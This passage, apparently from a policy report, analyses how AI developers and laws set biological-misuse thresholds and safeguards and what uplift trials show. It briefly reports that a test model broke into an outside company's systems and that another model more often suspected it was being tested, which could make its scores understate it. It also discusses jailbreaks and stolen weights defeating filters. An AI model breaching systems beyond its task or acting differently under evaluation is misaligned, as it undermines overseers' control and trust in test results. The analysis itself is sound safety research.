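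The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. The footnotes describe the user as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. With the model, the team could do everything from design to release that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-class specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that instead compared each model with the previous one could find little uplift every time while the total kept growing.

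In March 2025, Anthropic described a similar threshold as help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. The current wording is closer to Corry's riskification because it starts from a lack of skill that now prevents harm, rather than from a type of enemy.

The policy doesn't list the test results that would cross either threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in advance, and since October 2024 it has relied on written arguments about a model's abilities instead of preset tests. Its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.

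For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lower threshold, Anthropic will keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters on conversations, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, and security for the model. At the higher threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting such attacks early. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards, which would probably require security that can withstand most hacking operations by leading states.

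Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 rewrite, explains that the original policy used "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain ability. Earlier versions promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, prefers honesty about these constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

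### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the CDC's most serious class. It also reaches this threshold if, when connected to suitable equipment, it can carry out the whole process of engineering or making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

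OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then add deeper studies, such as probing by specialists or laboratory trials. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities because an attacker may later find better ways to draw them out. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not just the test scores, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

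OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model at the High level. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI's framework is likely to change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The reasons, neither of which concerned biology, were that one model seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks and another had broken into an outside company's systems during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing Critical threshold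 for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes newer procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one biological threshold. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, judged against a set of reference scenarios. The company runs "early warning" evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. If a model does reach it, the company can release the model only after an internal review finds the case for its safety adequate.

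### Ability and probability

None of these thresholds includes an estimate of how likely an attack is. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices to create a weapon or one that enables 100 percent.

Suppose ten novices a year would try to carry out an attack with a model's help. If 0.01 percent of attempts succeed with one model, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If half succeed with another model, it is five a year. Read literally, the High threshold could cover both models. If nobody tries, neither model leads to an attack. The threshold describes what a model can do for someone, and does not account for how many people want that help or how many of them the safeguards would stop.

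A risk threshold would address this directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they define how much danger is too much, which is what people care about. But risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They therefore recommend that companies first decide what level of risk is acceptable, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those when making decisions about models.

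Suppose a government decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by at most 1 in 1,000. If it expects ten attempts a year, the model can add no more than about 0.01 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. If it expects one attempt, the limit is 0.1 points. Experts would then have to work out what a model with that effect could do in a test. The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well, so the calculation should not be the basis for every release. But doing it once would at least show the assumptions behind a threshold.

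Companies already judge how much risk is acceptable without publishing figures. OpenAI's advisory group needs some idea of what is sufficient to decide that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Because the framework gives no figure, an outsider can't tell whether the group applied the same standard to two models. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, a measure of risk, but Google doesn't specify how much is severe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Having regulators set them would also partly answer the complaint that riskification lets experts decide what the public should tolerate.

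OpenAI can track a danger without judging it likely, as riskification allows. One of its criteria is that the danger must be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a path from the model to severe harm.

### Layered safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, developers combine several kinds of protection.

*Refusal training* teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It causes honest users little inconvenience, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past it.

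*Classifiers* are separate models that check a user's messages and the main model's answers. They can interrupt an answer partway through. They also block some legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions.

*Account monitoring* is slower and looks for patterns that a single message wouldn't reveal. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and human reviewers handle difficult cases. The company can then close an account or fix the exploited weakness.

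*Vetted access* lets trusted users do work that the filters would otherwise block. Anthropic planned to examine both an organization's trustworthiness and the benefit of its project. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a program announced in May 2026 for trusted developers who work on pandemic preparedness. Vetted access puts the burden of proof on the scientist who wants it, as precaution often does, but the penalty for failing is being denied a tool, which is much milder than detention.

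*Protection of model weights* means securing the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters and can usually train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's 2024 plan required more than one person to approve access to the weights and included fake weights as bait for intruders.

In *DNA order screening*, the seller compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. AI developers can't impose this on sellers, so their frameworks address it only indirectly, through promises to advise policymakers.

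Most of these layers work only if the user goes through the company's own service. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights avoids the classifiers, the monitoring and the vetting. DNA screening still applies to that person, which is a strong argument for it. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up these layers and would have to rely on refusal training, which users can undo.

Developers also choose which attackers to defend against. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. It reasoned that the danger at the lower biological threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make that possible. This reasoning is sensible for novices but weaker for the well-funded teams covered by the higher threshold, who might need only one stolen copy of the model.

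A developer then has to keep testing the layers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to search for jailbreaks. By Anthropic's own assessment, the system met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of all the outsiders in the company's paid bounties for attacking its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

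### Duties under the law

The EU's AI Act has been the strictest of the laws in force. It imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons among these systemic risks.

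A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories must always consider four risks, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers. They also set risk levels in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code therefore requires the kind of judgment that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want, but leaves developers to decide what counts as acceptable. If the European Commission disagrees, it can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever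 is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon as one way a model could contribute to such harm. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds, safeguards and protection of model weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't set a biological threshold or let an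 official stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators first passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this ban with disclosure requirements.

Biological design tools usually take much less computing power to train than the thresholds in the California and EU definitions, so the duties mostly apply to large general-purpose models. An expert may be using a specialized tool that these rules don't cover at all.

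Companies have responded with additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the California law and the European Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately, because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" for larger dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

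If the law obliges a company to follow only the document it files for legal purposes, promises it makes elsewhere may remain voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's commentary on the company's policies, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's legal framework is weaker than its scaling policy and contains nothing binding about how it uses models internally. The commentary also says that a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law.

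### The documents under the five questions

The table applies the five questions developed earlier from Corry's comparison. It covers only the parts of each document about biological misuse.

| | Cause of harm | Aim | Measures | Likelihood and harm | Can evidence relax them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model supplies missing skill to novices or funded teams | Govern | Lasting | COVID-19 scale for novel weapons; no probability | Only by revising the policy; it promises equal or stronger protection |
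| OpenAI | A model lowers barriers for novices or experts | Govern | Lasting; a halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Thousands of casualties; no probability | Yes, through new findings or a competitor's release |
| Google DeepMind | A model gives uplift to people with limited resources | Govern | Lasting | Severe expected harm; no figure | Through revision |
| EU Act and Code | A model lowers barriers or increases the impact of an attack | Govern | Lasting; the Commission can withdraw a model | Both required, in words or numbers | Partly; a model similar to a safe one needs less outside testing |
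| California and New York | A model contributes expert-level help | Govern | Lasting disclosure | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion; no probability | Yes, if the developer publishes and explains the change |

By Corry's standard, all five rows are riskified. The documents mention attackers throughout, and both companies' policies repeatedly use the terms "threat models" and "threat actors", but these are engineering terms for the ways harm could happen. The measures act on the model and the people who have access to it. Even the Commission's power to withdraw a model is an ordinary legal power that doesn't rest on a claim that survival justifies breaking the rules. The documents also don't demand zero risk. OpenAI's advisory group has to consider the risk that remains after the safeguards, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

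Company frameworks do less well at saying what evidence would justify relaxing a safeguard. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", so a trial showing that the danger was smaller than expected wouldn't by itself justify removing a filter. The company has relaxed other rules. In 2024 it decided that an early threshold for AI systems that copy themselves had been too cautious, and changed it so that reaching it would trigger more testing instead. The correction was reasonable, but Anthropic made it by rewriting the policy, and no earlier version had said what evidence would justify the change.

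OpenAI's clearest rule for reducing safeguards allows it to lower them if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. That release would make the world more dangerous, but OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less of the harm because attackers could use the other model.

### Halts, competition and benefits

OpenAI attaches conditions to that rule. It must confirm that the other release happened, find that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition still permits a gradual decline, because all companies' safeguards can weaken together even if each company keeps its own slightly better than the weakest competitor's.

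OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is the strongest on biology in the three company frameworks, but it lasts only until OpenAI itself specifies adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical and then released it with additional protections.

Anthropic's biological thresholds don't commit it to stopping anything. Its commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. It must also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse.

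Those conditions are becoming more relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document from the previous day, Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold. Even if Anthropic now counts as having a highly capable model on the way, the first commitment would apply only if it also had clear evidence of a lead.

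Anthropic can also pause training voluntarily. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in late November that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also proposed a law that would let regulators block both releases and internal training if the risk was unacceptable, a broader power than either American state has given its officials.

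Google DeepMind describes its recommended protections as measures for the whole industry, which will protect society only if other developers also adopt them. Most safeguards against misuse depend on wide adoption because an attacker can choose the least protected model, but this dependence also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

Anthropic's policy goes further by requiring each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. In Corry's scheme, weighing a danger against other goods belongs to ordinary politics, where the people affected can bargain over the result. At Anthropic, which earns money from the models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do the weighing. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if a major part of their case is that other developers' models would pose much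 of the danger anyway. The Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

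## What model tests and laboratory trials measure

A company's thresholds describe what a model could help somebody do. Testers judge this using harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, ranging from exam questions for the model to weeks of laboratory work by untrained people. The more realistic tests take longer, so most evidence about the newest models comes from tests that only loosely resemble real misuse.

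### Knowledge tests

In the simplest tests, testers ask a model factual questions and check its answers against a key. They sometimes also compare its score with those of human experts. OpenAI's 2026 test list for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, includes closed-ended questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Testers can easily reuse such questions for every new model.

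METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, explains that developers could once use below-expert scores on these tests to help rule out danger. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to teach anyone the answers. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so their scores no longer help rule out danger. High scores don't establish danger either, because a model can know a good deal of biology without being able to get a beginner through an experiment.

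Many of the questions also no longer distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). On a question of difficulty 0, a model of ability 3 succeeds 95 percent of the time and a model of ability 4 succeeds 98 percent, so the question barely separates them. A question of difficulty 4 separates them better, because they succeed 27 and 50 percent of the time.

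Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in these tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. Those gains are a better reason for concern than a high average score because the difficult tasks are relevant to real-world dangers, though so far only in theory.

Refusals make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs biological tests for AI, tested an unreleased model in 2026 on questions about human pathogens and molecular biology. Two older models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35 and 90 percent of these questions but did better than the new model on the ones they answered. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right scores 30 percent if refusals count as failures and 75 percent if testers leave them out. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, while the higher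 one is closer to what someone might get after bypassing the refusals, if the refused questions aren't harder than the rest.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover, so some tests measure whether a model can work out what went wrong and how to fix it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best known. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that it has 322 questions, and that about three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 percent. The latest models score between 55 and 61 percent without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

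Developers don't always use the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes a version of the test with 279 questions but reports results only for the 107 that don't require looking at an image. It warns against treating these results as scores on the full test. Leaving out the image questions matters because a beginner whose experiment has failed may have little information about it beyond how it looks.

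Virologists wrote the questions, so each one describes its problem in the right terms and includes the relevant details. A beginner might not notice the problem, or might leave out the one fact that explains it. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, so anyone who uses a score to judge how much a model would help with a weapon is assuming that the skill carries over to weapons work.

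OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test that is closer to daily laboratory work than earlier ones. In its 100 routine tasks, AI agents have to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from figures in published papers may miss how ambiguous ordinary results are. The agents are still interpreting someone else's data, though, which is easier than producing good data.

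### Planning studies

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. In a planning study, some of them plan an attack with a model's help and others without it, and specialists grade the plans.

The early studies are now mostly of historical interest. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with or without language models from 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). OpenAI ran a similar exercise with 100 participants and GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the exercise's result as at most a mild and non-significant improvement in accuracy.

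*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of an unreleased Amazon model, with 527 non-experts and tasks covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 139 people in the biology part had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. Each received a fictional attacker's life story, a small budget and a goal, and used these to plan an attack. Ninety began with only the internet, while 49 had the model from the start. The next day, 45 of the 90 revised their plans with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

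Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the model improved grades by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 percent of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The specialists rated the model's instruction at expert level or better in 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans. But the more skeptical of two panels put the average chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6 percent.

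The 10 percent rule works better for accuracy grades than for small probabilities. It requires a rise of ten points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If a model raised the chance of mass casualties from 1 percent to 5, the increase would not count as material uplift, even though success would be five times as likely. Comparing first and revised plans, by contrast, can overstate the model's effect. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement could come from having a second day to think.

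Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists were predicting what would happen. A plan that looks good may fail in the laboratory for a reason that neither the planner nor the grader foresaw.

### Uplift on computer tasks

Other controlled studies avoid the need for such predictions by giving people problems with known answers. The research division of Scale AI, an American company, published one in February 2026. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The beginners with AI scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, Hindustan Times reports, above the experts' average.

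A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the starting point. A rise from 5 to 21 percent correct is roughly fourfold, and so is a rise from 20 to 83, but someone who scores 21 percent still gets most answers wrong. The beginners' 28 percent is also far below what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may come from comparing different models, and some may come from users who asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

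Developers also study experts, who matter more for the thresholds on novel weapons. Anthropic gave expert teams two long research scenarios to work through with Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. One involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, which at eight hours a day is more than seven times the 16 hours. The estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

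No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model therefore seems to save experts a lot of time on proposals that probably wouldn't work. The time saved is also uncertain, because it is based on what participants and graders thought would have happened without the model. thezvi agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

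The tests may be getting less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real settings. If a model performs worse when a task looks like a test, its score will understate what it can do. This is a general worry about model testing rather than a finding about the biology results.

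Government institutes provide a partial check on developers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. It was also one of three outside organizations that tested Mythos 5.2 before release. One of Anthropic's system cards lists biological red teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But outsiders often can't tell how good the tests were. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 study that proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests and found that no developer's report met it.

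### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the most realistic study so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people to work in a laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The few earlier hands-on studies mostly had ten participants or fewer or were very short.

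The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers taught everyone to use language models and work safely, but didn't teach them laboratory methods. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group they came from.

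The main preregistered measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other measures were more favorable to AI. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this pattern a positive trend.

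Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they hadn't planned at the start. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74, which would reduce success by about a quarter, and 2.62, and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would be wrong, since the same model gave a multiplier of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

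### Why the result settles so little

The trial doesn't prove meaningful uplift, because its main measure showed none and the estimate of 1.4 came from a later analysis whose interval includes the possibility of no effect. But only nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, too few to rule out meaningful uplift. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. They calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. Even a tripling would have gone undetected about a quarter of the time.

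The trial is better evidence against very large effects. It makes an average improvement of more than 2.6 times per task look unlikely for beginners working under these conditions with mid-2025 models. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current danger after seeing the results.

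It is unclear how far the finding applies beyond the trial. Participants didn't have to acquire materials covertly or set up a laboratory, which would make real misuse harder. They also completed the tasks separately, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But a determined attacker might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are now more than a year old, and no randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026.

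### Missing skill or bad advice

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports a reanalysis of the trial by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, who studied the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It complicates the view, which many people took from the trial, that tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice, still keeps beginners from dangerous work. The reanalysis concentrated on a task in which people had to choose the right materials and method before starting the hands-on work, a choice that a model could in principle make for them.

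The original analysis may have overstated how often people failed for lack of hands-on skill. It recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 (21 percent) completed the task, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent. The true rate may be lower, because people who made the right choice may also have been more skilled in the laboratory.

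Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for tasks where bad advice was the obstacle, but nobody has repeated the trial yet.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues, including Jia and Chandler Bostock, argue that the skill barrier was never very high. They distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks without supervision, from expert judgment, which takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic techniques. As evidence that beginners can learn these, they cite the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year.

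Those students usually have teachers and equipment, so they are a poor model for somebody working alone in secret. Still, the trial supports part of the argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn such work from a mentor. Basic skills therefore seem easier to acquire than many people assumed, but very few participants in either group could put them together to complete the whole core sequence in eight weeks.

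### The whole-chain criticism

A broader objection is that these tests examine only pieces of what an attacker would have to do. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues raised this in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), before the large trials. They argued that anyone who claims AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how the harm would occur and a rigorous way to test it. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted researchers to consider the whole chain from information to harm.

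Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan, a 20 percent chance of acquiring what it requires, a 5 percent chance of producing the agent and a 20 percent chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of completing all four stages is 0.1 percent. A model that makes planning perfect can only double that, to 0.2 percent, while one that raises the chance of production from 5 to 50 percent increases it tenfold, to 1 percent. Tests that concentrate on planning can therefore show a large improvement at a stage that was not the main obstacle.

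The criticism's assessment of 2024 models is out of date, but its point about the chain still applies to newer studies. Gupta and colleagues covered most of the chain, but only on paper, while Hong and colleagues tested real laboratory work but left out acquisition and release. Running the full experiment would be unethical, so policymakers could get complete proof only from an actual attack.

METR answers the demand for more proof by pointing first to how long testing takes. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and the companies released four new frontier models during it. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Safeguards are also slow to build, and the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests probably took months. A company that starts work on safeguards only after a trial shows danger will have no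 reliable ones ready when the result arrives. METR therefore wants companies to develop safeguards early and to decide in advance which results would require them.

This is a strong argument for preparing safeguards, but a weaker one for imposing the strictest version immediately. METR treats the two decisions separately and acknowledges that filters also block legitimate scientific questions. It proposes large trials about every six months to check what the quicker tests suggest. In the meantime, a company could tolerate somewhat more risk if misuse is unlikely and it can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. The trial's cost of $1.9 million isn't prohibitive, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. METR considers skilled staff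 scarcer than money.

Critics and evaluators agree that better evidence is necessary and disagree mainly about what to do until it exists. The critics' position could leave a dangerous model unguarded for months, while the evaluators' position could restrict useful research because of a danger that later proves small. METR's proposal to decide in advance which results would be decisive would help with both problems if companies also accepted a reassuring trial as a possible reason to remove a filter.

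### Ability without intent

All these studies measure ability, which suits a riskified policy. In Corry's terms, ability is a condition that makes harm possible, and governments and developers can use the results to find where they might change it. If bad advice stopped beginners in 2025, better models will weaken that barrier, and filtering the models' answers will become more important. Screening the customers of companies that sell materials may do more good if the obstacle is acquiring them.

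None of the studies shows whether anyone wants to cause the harm. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a motive as part of the exercise, and Hong and colleagues paid theirs to learn laboratory skills. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as police work or account monitoring. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That phrase describes what the work could support but doesn't establish what the scientists intended. The case also involved trained people, whereas the largest trials tested beginners.

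A speaker can still use test results to describe a threat. "AI outperforms 94 percent of virologists" sounds like a warning of an imminent attack, although it describes performance on troubleshooting questions. A claim about an attack also requires assumptions about who would try, how often, and what else would stop them. Depending on those assumptions, even a large uplift can imply a much smaller increase in risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

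## Estimates of how likely and how harmful an AI-assisted attack is

Turning a test result into a level of risk requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill. Riskification doesn't require these numbers, but calling something a risk suggests that somebody has them, and a few researchers have tried to estimate them. Their central estimates are fairly close, but the ranges are so wide that the agreement may not mean much.

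### How pathway models work

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses pathway models, which trace each danger from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological misuse, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin notes that people who manage AI risks put less emphasis on numbers than other users of risk models do. Many of their pathway models are flowcharts, which can show that DNA screening might interrupt an attack but not what share of attempts it would stop.

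The simplest numerical estimate of expected deaths per year multiplies the number of people able to carry out an attack by the share who try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths an epidemic would cause. AI could change any of these factors, and doubling one of them doubles the estimate.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

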